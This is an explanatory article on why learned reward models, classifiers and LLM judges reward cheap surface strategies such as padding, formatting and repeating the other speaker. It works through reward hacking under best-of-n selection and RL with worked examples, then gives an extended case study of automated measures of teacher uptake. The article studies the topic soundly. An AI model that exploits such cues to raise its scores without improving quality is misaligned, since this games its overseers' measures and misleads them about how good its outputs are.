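# Surface strategies that score well on learned reward models, classifiers and automated judges

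## Why does a learned scorer reward cheap strategies?

A learned scorer is a model trained on examples to assign a score or label to a piece of text. People build such models because the qualities they care about, such as helpfulness or good teaching, have no formula, and because paying readers to judge every text is slow and expensive. Developers collect a limited set of judgements, fit a model to them and use it to score new text. People use the scores to rank chatbots, select training data, give teachers feedback on their lessons and, with the largest consequences, train other models to score well.

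A surface strategy is an easy, repeatable way of writing that raises a scorer's score without a matching rise in the intended quality, which is what the scorer's builders want it to measure. Common candidates are padding an answer, breaking it into bullet points and repeating the other speaker's words, though each sometimes does help. A scorer works from text alone and can only use features that accompanied the intended quality in its training examples, many of which are far easier to produce than the quality itself.

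### Classifiers, reward models and automated judges

A text classifier takes one or two texts and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set. Its developers train it on correctly labeled examples until it gives the correct labels a high probability. Some classifiers that measure teaching take a student's remark and the teacher's reply and estimate whether the reply builds on the remark, which education researchers call uptake.

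A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. Its training data are comparisons: for one prompt, an answer that a person or another model chose, and an answer that the same judge rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard loss, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

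L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the model's score. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and the loss is small when that probability is high. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the chosen answer gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a lead of 2 points for the rejected answer gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. As Lambert notes, the label "chosen" records only which answer the judge preferred, and both answers in a pair may be wrong. The loss also doesn't take into account why the judge preferred an answer. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, scoring longer answers higher reduces the loss, just as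 scoring accurate answers higher does.

An automated judge is a language model that grades an answer or compares two. It takes in written instructions, the question and the answers, and it gives out a mark or a verdict. A well-known early prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, asks for attention to helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge to disregard the length and the order of the answers. A judge of this sort may need no labelled examples of the quality at all, since it relies on what the language model absorbed in its general training, although some developers also train models specially for judging. That moves the source of error without removing it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, point out that a policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts aims at one model's approximation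 of human values, blind spots and linguistic biases included. (The policy is the model whose outputs the scorer scores.)

### A cue that is right four times in five

Suppose people write 1,000 training replies, half of them good, and a cue such as a stock phrase of acknowledgement appears in 80% of the good replies and 20% of the poor ones.

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
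| Good replies | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Poor replies | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Suppose too that the scorer can use only this cue. Of the 500 replies with the cue, 400 are good, so the best estimate of the probability that any one of them is good is 0.8. For each reply without the cue, the best estimate is 0.2. If the scorer labels every reply with the cue good and every other reply poor, it is right about 800 of the 1,000 replies, or 80%. Its average score over all the replies is 0.5, which equals the true share of good ones.

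Suppose a policy now puts the cue into every reply, but only 10% of its replies are good. Every reply still scores 0.8, so the policy gets the highest average this scorer can give. The human writers averaged 0.5, although half of their replies were good. The scorer's classification is correct for one in ten of the policy's replies.

A reward model does no better. Suppose each good reply is paired with a poor one and recorded as chosen. Only the good reply has the cue in 64% of pairs, only the poor reply has it in 4%, and the two do not differ in the remaining 32%. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the cue adds ln(64/4), or about 2.77 points, to a reply's score. Counting ties as half right, this model also orders 80% of pairs correctly, but it adds the full 2.77 points to any reply with the cue pasted in. The size of this bonus depends on how often the writers of good and poor replies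 used the cue. If the cue had appeared in 60% of good replies and 40% of poor ones, it would add only 0.81 points. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a related theorem: when no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on the distribution the answers came from.

Developers usually check a scorer by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, examples set aside before training. That check misses this problem because the held-out replies come from the same writers and the cue marks good replies among them at the same rate, so the scorer is again right 80% of the time. A larger test set would only make the 80% estimate more precise. The 200 errors in every 1,000 are all good replies without the cue or poor replies with it, but to notice this pattern, one must already suspect the cue and sort the errors by it. Lambert distinguishes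 this failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas here the scorer generalises well and the policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score is only a proxy for the quality of the replies.

Two reward models can match in held-out accuracy and differ in what they reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model from a Qwen base model and another from a Llama base model, using the same pool of preference data. They reduced the Qwen model's share of the data until both were 79.8% accurate. Neither model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, while the Llama model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and the policies that the team trained on them diverged accordingly.

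A positive correlation between score and quality, like high accuracy, doesn't guarantee that optimising the score will improve quality. In the example, the two correlate at 0.6 among the human replies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and calls it hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. The example meets this definition with the human writers as the base policy, because the share of good replies falls from 50% to 10%. The definition allows proxy and true reward to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows, where a held-out test has little or no data. In simulated environments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also reports reward hacking alongside clearly positive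 correlations between proxy and true reward, with a negative correlation in only one of four environments. The correlations were lower for fully trained policies than for early ones, but still high.

Measuring the gap requires a gold score, a more trusted measure of the intended quality. In the example it is the count of good replies. In practice it may come from careful human readers or a stronger model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold score and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels it produced. This let them compare both scores on as many answers as they liked without paying for human labels. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out the possibility that human labels may not capture what people want, and they cite a robot hand that learned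 from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. A gold score can also be wrong, and when it shares a weakness with the scorer, comparing the two won't reveal the error.

### The flaw, selection and training

The scorer in the example is already flawed when its own training ends. Suppose one in ten of a language model's replies is good, and the model uses the cue in half of its good replies and half of its poor ones. The scorer gives these replies 0.5 on average, so the average score is 0.4 higher than the quality before anyone has optimised anything.

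Best-of-n sampling selects for high scores without changing the model, by drawing n replies to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. Whether this improves quality depends on the pool of replies as well as on the scorer. With n = 4, at least one of the model's replies has the cue fifteen times in sixteen, and the average score of the kept replies rises to 0.76. Still, only one in ten of them is good, as before. When the replies come from the human writers instead, the share of good replies rises to 76% along with the score, because in that pool the good replies are still the ones with the cue.

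Selection can only choose from replies the model already writes. If the cue turns up once in 1,000 replies, the best of 16 will include it for about 1.6% of prompts and the best of 256 for about 23%. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it updates the model's weights after the scorer rates its replies, making high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. After many rounds, a rare habit can appear in every conversation, even with no scorer present.

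Developers who train a policy in this way usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises its average score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's own replies, the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become than it was at the start. Replies that the starting model would hardly ever have written are therefore costly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

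π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

The ideal policy π* multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply y by an exponential of the score. The reward model above adds 2.77 points for the cue. If the starting model uses the cue once in 1,000 replies, the ideal policy uses it in 1.6% of replies at τ = 1 and in 98.5% at τ = 0.25, where the penalty is weaker.

The same formula shows that replies with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. If a tenth of the starting model's replies are good, with or without the cue, then a tenth of the final policy's replies are good at every value of τ. The penalty preserves that share but adds no information about quality. Without the penalty, the share could be anything from none to all, because any policy that always uses the cue earns the same score.

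Surface strategies also add little to the KL penalty. Going from the cue in half of all replies to the cue in every reply takes a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, while raising the share of good replies from 10% to 90% would take at least 1.76. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. In their experiments, gold scores rose and later fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

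Laidlaw and colleagues are more hopeful about staying close to the starting model. They prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from it gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker penalty is enough when the proxy correlates better with true reward. They also argue for measuring distance differently, with a χ² divergence over the states and actions a policy visits. The two findings are compatible because the proof requires the proxy and true reward to be correlated under the base policy, and they are not when the language model uses the cue in good and poor replies alike.

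To help distinguish a built-in preference from learned exploitation, Wang, Du and colleagues compared training a policy against a reward model with best-of-n sampling against the same reward model. They took the part of the reward model's score that a gold score did not support, stripped the formatting from the answers, rescored them and measured how much the unsupported part shrank. For a Qwen policy trained on a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for −20% of the unsupported gain after 100 training steps and 35% after 600. Under best-of-n, with up to 256 draws from the same starting model, it accounted for none. An audit by best-of-n alone would therefore have missed this use of formatting, which the policy developed during training. The percentages may not carry over to larger systems, because these models have one to two billion parameters and the gold score itself comes from a pair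 of reward models.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general observation is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Gao and colleagues credit the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin's 1996 essay on accountability. They trace many of the ideas to Goodhart and to Donald Campbell's 1969 article on reforms as experiments.

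Reinforcement learning researchers use the term reward hacking for a policy that does well by the reward it trains on and badly by the one its designers had in mind. They disagree about where to draw the line. Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of an unhackable proxy in 2022 and found that only the true reward itself, up to scaling, satisfies it, so practically every learned scorer would count as hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a test that it notes is less strict, which compares the trained policy with a base policy. This test usefully separates a mediocre result from one that is worse than no optimisation at all.

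Wang, Tian and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits: surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the weaknesses of a particular evaluator, or the tools and logs through which people observe the system. Surface features include verbosity and flattering agreement, and the survey describes exploiting them as the most common form of reward hacking. The researchers' hypothesis, meant to organise existing findings, is that a single score compresses many considerations, so very different behaviours get the same score. This is true by construction in the 80/20 example, where a good reply and a poor reply both get 0.8 if they contain the cue.

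### Features that are partly valid

A cue unrelated to quality would be a comparatively easy problem, because the scorer should ignore it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the usual intuition that spurious features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. That description covers two different situations, which *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary to a negative verdict but rarely sufficient for one, so even an ideal reader has to take account of it.

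Their example, word overlap, is similar to repeating another speaker's words. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and replacing almost any of the shared words breaks the inference. Overlap is therefore nearly necessary in such pairs, but many sentences share all their words without one following from the other. Joshi and colleagues tested a standard classifier, RoBERTa-large, on a challenge set of fully overlapping pairs. It was right on 99.9% of the pairs where the inference held and 56.2% of those where it did not. On high-overlap pairs from the classifier's ordinary development data, the figures were 97.1% and 93.6%. Because overlap is partly valid evidence, it is hard to measure how much the classifier over-relies on it. The challenge set also used constructions that were rare in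 training, such as the passive, so part of the apparent dependence on overlap may have been trouble with grammar.

Gao and colleagues also describe two ways a reward model can go wrong over length. Informative answers may tend to be longer, even though lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Or length may help within the range of the training answers and stop helping beyond it, while the score continues to rise. They also work out a milder case, in which the score equals quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real, and quality never falls as the score rises. Their gold scores did fall, so they suspect that features were pushed outside the range where they had been informative. The value of length can also depend on which model writes the answer. In the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues,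 the gold score rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell with it for the Llama policies.

It therefore matters how much a feature is worth once people produce it to raise the score, and the training data do not determine this. Suppose the cue in the 80/20 example is repeating a student's words, which can show that the teacher was listening. Among replies without it, 20% are good. Teachers then learn that repetition raises the score and add it to all of these replies. Suppose also that having to repeat the words makes some of them listen better, so that one in ten of the poor replies becomes good. The share of good replies rises from 20% to 28%, while the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

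## How is teacher uptake measured, and what does repeating a student score?

When a student explains, "I added 30 to 70," the teacher can say "Okay", repeat the sentence, ask where the 70 came from or call on someone else. Education researchers want to know how often teachers do each of these things, because studies have linked uptake, or building on students' ideas, to higher achievement. Trained observers have usually coded lessons by hand, which few school systems can afford on a large scale. Software can score thousands of transcripts cheaply, but its developers first have to decide what counts as uptake. They also need to know how much of the score a teacher could earn just by repeating what students say.

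### What counts as uptake

*Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes three functions of uptake in conversation. It connects one utterance to the next. It shows that the speaker has understood the other person's remark and accepts it as shared knowledge, which linguists call grounding. It also shares the floor, because continuing from someone's words treats them as important.

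Repetition can do some of all three, but the scholars they draw on value it differently. The linguist Deborah Tannen argued in 1987 that repetition is a common and effective way to show one is listening and to hold a conversation together. James Collins in 1982 and Martin Nystrand and colleagues in 1997 reserved high uptake for teachers who follow up on a student's contribution with a question or an elaboration. By Tannen's account, "Okay, you added 30 to 70" already shows that the teacher is listening, but it wouldn't count as high uptake for Collins or Nystrand because it adds no question or elaboration. The two positions are compatible if a bare repetition earns some credit, but less than a question that follows from the student's reasoning.

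TalkMoves, a coding scheme for mathematics lessons, separates these replies more finely. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) describes a teacher as restating when they repeat a student's contribution verbatim, revoicing when they rephrase it in academic language, and pressing for reasoning when they ask the student to explain. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", replying "You added 30 to 70" would be restating, "So you found the sum of the two numbers" would be revoicing, and "Why did you add them?" would be pressing for reasoning. A teacher only has to hear a remark to restate it, but revoicing requires some understanding of the idea, and asking a good question also requires a sense of where the student's reasoning might lead.

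Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Demszky and colleagues call repeating a student's words "revoicing", and some later classifiers merge restating and revoicing into one label. Two studies that report on "revoicing" may therefore measure different behaviour.

### The expert ratings

Demszky and colleagues needed exchanges rated by people to test a measure of uptake. They knew of no public dataset of these, so they built one from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) had collected the transcripts between 2010 and 2013 from 317 teachers in four New England school districts. The researchers kept only exchanges in which the student's remark had at least five words, because even experts found it hard to rate replies to remarks such as "yes" or "one-third". They sampled 2,246 of the about 55,000 exchanges that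 remained.

Thirteen raters with experience in teaching and classroom observation rated the exchanges, with three raters for each one. They could read the lesson topic and the two utterances before the exchange. If the exchange was about mathematics, they rated uptake as low, mid or high, based on how much the teacher showed that they were following what the student was saying or trying to say. Developing the scheme and completing the ratings took six months.

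The raters often disagreed. On average, a rater's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.474 with the mean of the other two raters' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the exchanges in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders are unrelated. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on the exact labels beyond what chance would produce, was 0.286. Demszky and colleagues note that widely used classroom observation instruments reach similar levels of agreement.

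The gold score is the average of the three raters' standardised scores. Averaging reduces the effect of individual disagreements, but it can't correct a tendency that all the raters share. The instructions leave room for a shared tendency to credit repetition, because a teacher who repeats a remark shows that they heard it, and a careful rater could reward that even if the teacher adds nothing. The rating screen used the phrase "active listening", which raters found easier to interpret than "uptake". The researchers treat the two as synonyms, but a teacher can listen actively without building on what they hear.

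The published examples suggest that the raters looked for more than repetition. When a student explained a subtraction and the teacher asked "Why did we take away 10?", most raters marked the response high. Another teacher also got a high rating for repeating a student's sentence, "There's not enough seeds", and then asking how the student knew right away that an answer made no sense. "You got it. That's a good thought" got a mid rating, and a teacher who only called on the next student got a low one.

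### Counting the student's words

The simplest measures in the 2021 paper involve no learning at all. The best of them is the share of the student's content words that turn up in the teacher's reply:

overlap(s, t) = (content words of s that also occur in t) / (content words of s)

Here s is the student's remark and t is the teacher's reply. Before counting, the researchers removed punctuation and common function words such as "I" and "to", and they reduced words to their stems so that "added" matches "adding". In "I added 30 to 70", this leaves three content words: "added", "30" and "70". The paper uses this remark to illustrate different kinds of uptake, and applying the formula to its five sample replies gives these scores:

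| Teacher's reply | Kind of uptake | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Okay. | Acknowledgement | 0 |
| Good, you did the first step. | Reformulation | 0 |
| Okay, you added 30 to 70. | Acknowledgement and repetition | 1 |
| And you got what? | Collaborative completion | 0 |
| Where did the 70 come from? | Elaboration | 1/3 |

This order is wrong by the classroom definition of high uptake. The question about the 70 asks the student to explain a step, yet it scores only a third as high as the repetition. "And you got what?" prompts the student to finish the calculation and gets the same score as "Okay".

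The formula also doesn't count anything the teacher adds. "You added 30 to 70. Now put your pencils down" would score 1, because all three content words are there. The researchers also tried measures that penalise extra words, but these agreed less well with the expert ratings. The share of the teacher's words that come from the student reached a Spearman correlation of 0.440, and Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two utterances combined, reached 0.450. Simple overlap, which has no such penalty, reached 0.523, the highest of the three. The likely reason is that experts give the highest ratings to replies like the one in the seeds example, where the teacher repeated the remark and then asked a long question, and a penalty for extra words would lower the scores of those replies.

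More sophisticated measures of similarity did worse than overlap. Demszky and colleagues tried two neural models that turn each whole utterance into a list of numbers and compare the lists. The models reached 0.390 and 0.448. A measure that matches each of the student's words with the most similar word in the reply did nearly as well as overlap, at 0.518. This result surprised the researchers, but similarity of meaning may be the wrong thing to look for. "Where did the 70 come from?" is a good reply to "I added 30 to 70" partly because it does not mean the same thing.

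### Telling the true reply from random ones

The paper's main measure instead assumes that a reply that takes up a remark should depend on it. A reader who knows the student's remark should then be able to pick out the teacher's reply from among utterances from other exchanges. Demszky and colleagues argue that a reply that looks no different from a random one can't be uptake, because it doesn't connect to the remark, show understanding of it or share the floor with the student.

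To turn this into a number, let p(t|s) be the probability that a teacher answers remark s with reply t, and let q(t) be the probability of drawing t at random from all the teachers' utterances. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows a reader either a true reply or a random one. The best possible estimate of the probability that the reply is the true one is:

D(t, s) = p(t|s) / (p(t|s) + q(t))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two distributions of replies are. It is the average of two KL divergences, one from the true replies to an equal mixture of both distributions, and one from the random replies to the same mixture. The mixture is m = (p + q)/2, so p/m equals 2D and q/m equals 2(1 − D). Substituting these gives:

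JSD = log 2 + ½ · E_true[log D(t, s)] + ½ · E_random[log(1 − D(t′, s))]

E_true is an average over true replies to s, E_random is an average over random replies t′, and the logarithms are natural ones. To score one particular reply, the researchers keep that reply in the first term instead of averaging, which gives the pointwise version:

pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ · log D(t, s) + ½ · E_random[log(1 − D(t′, s))]

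If the reader can only guess, D is ½ for every reply and the score is 0. If the reader always recognises the true reply and never mistakes a random one for it, both logarithms are 0 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reader gives the true reply a probability of 0.9 and every random reply 0.1, the score is 0.59. A single reply can score below 0 if it looks more like a random utterance than an answer to the remark.

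The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the two half terms. As printed, it gives 2 log 2 at chance and falls to log 2 as discrimination becomes perfect, so greater dependence would mean a lower score. The paper's formula for estimating the score from a classifier's loss L has the same error and should read log 2 − ½L instead of log 2 + ½L. These must be misprints, because the paper also states that the pointwise scores average to the JSD and that any classifier gives a lower bound on it, and both statements hold only with the corrected sign. The results aren't affected, because the researchers used the classifier's output, its estimate of D, as the uptake score, and for a given remark that output rises and falls with the corrected pJSD.

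The classifier is BERT-base, a 2018 language model that the researchers trained further to tell real exchanges from false ones. The roughly 259,000 real exchanges came from the NCTE lessons, an online tutoring company and Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. For each real exchange, the researchers made three false ones by pairing the first speaker's remark with random replies from the same source. Training required no expert ratings of uptake, so the method can be used where ratings are scarce or privacy rules limit sharing.

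The argument for the measure gives a reason to think that uptake requires dependence, but not that dependence implies uptake. The score nevertheless treats more dependence as more uptake. A teacher who snaps "No, I told you not to add 30" depends heavily on the student's remark without building on it. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, dependence may be close to necessary for uptake but not sufficient. In one of the paper's own examples, a student offered to prove that an answer was three hundred, and the teacher replied "and you think it's -?" The dependence measure put this reply in the middle half of all scores, while the experts put it in the bottom quarter.

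### Why a copied remark should also score well here

Copying a student's words probably also scores well on the dependence measure, although the measure was meant to capture more than repetition. Random replies come from other exchanges, mostly in other lessons, so they seldom contain the words a student has just used. A reply containing "30" and "70" is therefore much more likely to be the true reply to "I added 30 to 70" than a randomly drawn one.

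Suppose that 30% of true replies share a distinctive word with the student's remark, that only 2% of random replies do, and that the classifier uses no other information. For a reply with a shared word, D is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or 0.94. For a reply without one, it is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.98), or 0.42. The corresponding pointwise scores are 0.37 and −0.04. This calculation doesn't depend on what the teacher did with the word. The training labels don't capture that either, because they record only whether a reply really followed the remark. If a teacher in the training data repeated a student absent-mindedly and moved on, the exchange still counted as a real pair.

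This is an inference from how the measure works, and a trained classifier might not behave as the ideal one would. Teachers who repeat a student normally change "I" to "you", so the classifier would have met few replies that copy a remark word for word. Classifiers can behave unpredictably on unusual text, though in theory the rarity of exact copies shouldn't matter, because they are even rarer among random replies than among true ones. BERT can also learn which words matter. When a student said "oh, i see it. i see it", the teacher went on to talk about a new fraction and happened to use the word "see". Word overlap put this reply in the top quarter, while the experts put it in the bottom quarter. The classifier put it in the middle half, so it also overrated the reply, but by less.

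The 2021 paper comes closest to testing this with a comparison on Switchboard, where earlier researchers had labelled what each utterance was doing. Demszky and colleagues converted the dependence and overlap scores to percentiles and compared the medians for five kinds of reply. Dependence scores were higher than overlap scores for all five, by a wide margin for answers, reformulations, collaborative completions and acknowledgements, and by a small one for repetitions. The researchers conclude that the two measures capture repetition similarly. This supports the inference, because overlap gives near-copies its highest scores by construction.

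It is still indirect evidence. The repetitions in Switchboard are ones that speakers chose to make in real conversations, and many of them probably did serve a purpose. The classifier had also trained on part of the same collection. The paper reports no experiment in which the researchers fed the classifier constructed copies of students' remarks, with or without a useful follow-up, so how well a verbatim copy would score remains unmeasured there. (A later section describes how such probes work.)

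### How closely the measures match the raters

Overlap reached a Spearman correlation of 0.523 with the expert ratings, and the dependence measure reached 0.540. Demszky and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they ran a t-test across 1,000 random resamples of the same data, which can make even a very small difference look certain if enough resamples are drawn. The size of the difference is more informative, because it shows that the neural network behind the dependence measure, trained on more than a quarter of a million exchanges, agreed with the experts only slightly better than a count of shared words did.

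Both measures come close to the level of agreement among the experts. In a pilot in which all 13 raters scored the same 70 exchanges, the average correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.539. A model's correlation can exceed this figure because, as the researchers note, it is calculated against an average of three raters, which is less noisy than one rater's judgement. When the researchers trained BERT directly on 80% of the expert ratings and tested it on the rest, it reached 0.618, so the ratings evidently contained more that could be predicted than either unsupervised measure captured.

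The overall correlations are close, but the measures disagree on some exchanges. The researchers took 67 exchanges with above-average uptake where one measure was much closer to the experts than the other, and labelled what the teachers were doing. The odds of finding a prompt for elaboration, such as "what does it mean?", were 4.25 times as high where the dependence measure did better as where overlap did better. Reformulations and answers to questions were also more common where the dependence measure did better, but with so few exchanges those differences could have been due to chance. By the classroom definition, prompts for elaboration are the best examples of high uptake, so the dependence measure's small overall advantage includes some of the cases that matter most for teaching.

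Neither measure detected more unusual forms of uptake. In one exchange, a student pointed out, "you put a one instead of a two." The teacher agreed, thanked the student, said the number was too high and asked one student, "how many times do you think?" The experts put this reply in the top quarter, but both measures put it in the bottom quarter. The teacher acted on the student's remark but used almost none of the student's words.

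### When repetition is good teaching

Demszky and colleagues averaged the uptake scores over whole conversations and compared them with separate judgements of quality in three settings, because a measure could match raters' judgements of single exchanges and still be a poor guide to the quality of the lesson. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations higher the outcome was, on average, when the uptake score was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the number of scored exchanges in each conversation.

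| Setting | Outcome | Dependence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCTE lessons: spoken, whole class | Observers' rating of the use of student contributions | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| NCTE lessons: spoken, whole class | Observers' rating of mathematics instruction | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Simulated classroom: spoken, small group | Quality of the teacher's feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Online tutoring: written, one-to-one | Student satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008 (not significant) |
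| Online tutoring: written, one-to-one | Tutor manager's rating | 0.063 | 0.021 (not significant) |

In the classroom lessons, counting repeated words predicted the observers' ratings slightly better than the dependence measure did. In the simulation, 117 trainee teachers discussed a text with student avatars, which a trained actor controlled from the same script each time. The two measures did about equally well, although the dependence classifier had not been trained on any of these sessions. Because the students' side was scripted, differences between the sessions are unlikely to come from some teachers having more talkative students.

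In written tutoring, by contrast, overlap had no detectable relationship with either outcome across 4,604 sessions, while the dependence measure had a small but significant relationship with both. The researchers suggest that repetition is useful when many people are listening, because a teacher who repeats a quiet answer in a noisy classroom makes sure that everyone has heard it and can respond. In a written conversation between two people, the student's words are already on the screen, and both can assume that the other has read them.

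This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Unlike the lessons, the tutoring sessions were written and had one student each, but they also differed in who judged their quality and what the judges were asked to judge. The dependence classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on exchanges from the same tutoring company. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary the setting while measuring the outcome the same way.

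The tutoring transcripts give some idea of what students valued. In one highly rated session about pendulums, a student asked whether energy would pass between them once they touched, and the tutor answered that they didn't even need to touch. In a poorly rated one, the tutor responded to questions and guesses with "thanks for your question", "great answer!" and "great try!". Sessions had more tutor questions and more exclamation marks when the dependence measure predicted satisfaction better than overlap did. The researchers used exclamation marks as a rough sign of approval, but the poorly rated tutor used plenty of them too, so they are at best another partly valid cue.

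Demszky and colleagues compare the size of these coefficients with the average effect of a successful educational intervention. That comparison is generous because the coefficients describe differences between observed conversations, and teachers who repeat students' words may also be more experienced or teach calmer classes. Only an experiment can show whether raising the score would improve learning, and trials of automatic feedback to teachers come later.

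Other evidence about outcomes is mixed. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) describes a classifier trained to recognise high uptake in the same collection of lessons. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.121 with teachers' value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' test results. This is useful support because hearing a teacher repeat things cannot directly sway a test result, as it can an observer's rating. But the classifier was trained to recognise high uptake, so the correlation is little evidence about bare repetition.

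Kupor, Morgan and Demszky (2023), in *Measuring Five Accountable Talk Moves to Improve Instruction at Scale*, found less encouraging results in small online groups learning to program. They trained classifiers for five teaching moves and tested whether how often instructors used each move was related to student attendance, course ratings and completed assignments. Revoicing, which they defined as restating a student's idea while anticipating what the student meant, was the only move with no significant relationship to any of the three. Connecting the discussion to students' earlier ideas had the strongest positive relationships with all three. Adding on, which they defined as building on students' ideas, was associated with slightly higher ratings but lower attendance and fewer completed assignments, perhaps because instructors who did it a lot were explaining too much. Their revoicing classifier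 was not very accurate, and that alone could have hidden a real relationship. Still, a move associated with good teaching in a fourth-grade classroom may not be associated with it everywhere.

### How later classifiers label restating and revoicing

Most later studies label which move a teacher made, not how well they made it. People agree more easily on the type of move than on its quality. The experts who labelled the TalkMoves transcripts reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is only loosely comparable with agreement on the uptake ratings, because the two projects used different labels and different versions of kappa.

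Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy on each move as an F1 score. The score combines precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and is high only when both are high. For revoicing, Kupor and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.45 with RoBERTa and 0.50 with GPT-3.

Vanacore and Kizilcec tested six large language models on TalkMoves in December 2025, giving them the definitions and examples that human coders use. The models were far better at recognising restating than revoicing. With every example from the coding manual, Claude 4.5 Opus found 93% of the restating utterances, and 58% of its restating labels were correct. For revoicing, it found 60%, and only 23% of its labels were correct. The extra examples seem to have made it worse at recognising revoicing, as its F1 fell from 0.40 with three examples per move to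 0.33 with the full set. The researchers point out that restating is explicit in the words, whereas recognising revoicing requires working out how the teacher reshaped the idea.

Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *EduBehaviors*, got better results by breaking the judgement into smaller ones. A language model marks each teacher utterance as true or false on about a hundred plain statements, such as whether it poses a new exercise or corrects a mistake. A simple statistical model, fitted to the experts' labels, then combines these answers with the presence of common words to choose a TalkMoves label. The F1 scores from the two studies compare as follows:

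| Study and method | Restating | Revoicing |
|---|---|---|
| Vanacore and Kizilcec: Claude 4.5 Opus, all examples | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Vanacore and Kizilcec: GPT-5, three examples per move | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Bernado and colleagues: Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Bernado and colleagues: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Bernado and colleagues: small encoders without the preceding talk | 0.37 | 0.22 |
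| Bernado and colleagues: common words only | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The improvement can't be attributed to newer models alone, because the 2026 method learned from expert labels, the 2025 prompts included only a few examples, and the two studies used different samples of lessons. Within each study, though, restating is easier to detect than revoicing with every method in the table. Restating takes the least effort of the moves teachers can make, and it is among the easiest to detect.

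The small encoders receive only the teacher's utterance. They nearly match Claude Opus 5 at recognising when a teacher presses for reasoning (0.73 against 0.75), which is often clear from the question itself. Their scores fall sharply on restating and revoicing because they can't detect whether the teacher is repeating the student without the student's remark. A classifier that receives the remark, as the stronger systems do, can label these moves accurately, but it can also use shared words as a cue.

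*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) tried to catch wrong labels by examining the explanations that language models give for them. It trained a separate checker for each move, which used the words of the explanation to judge whether the label was correct. The checker for restating reached an F1 of 0.78, helped by phrases such as "exact words", while the one for pressing for reasoning reached only 0.48. So restating is comparatively easy to verify as well as to detect. But a verified label confirms only that the teacher repeated the student, not whether the repetition helped. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) notes more generally that such measures capture whether a move is present rather than how good it is, and that their accuracy depends on how closely a new setting resembles the training data.

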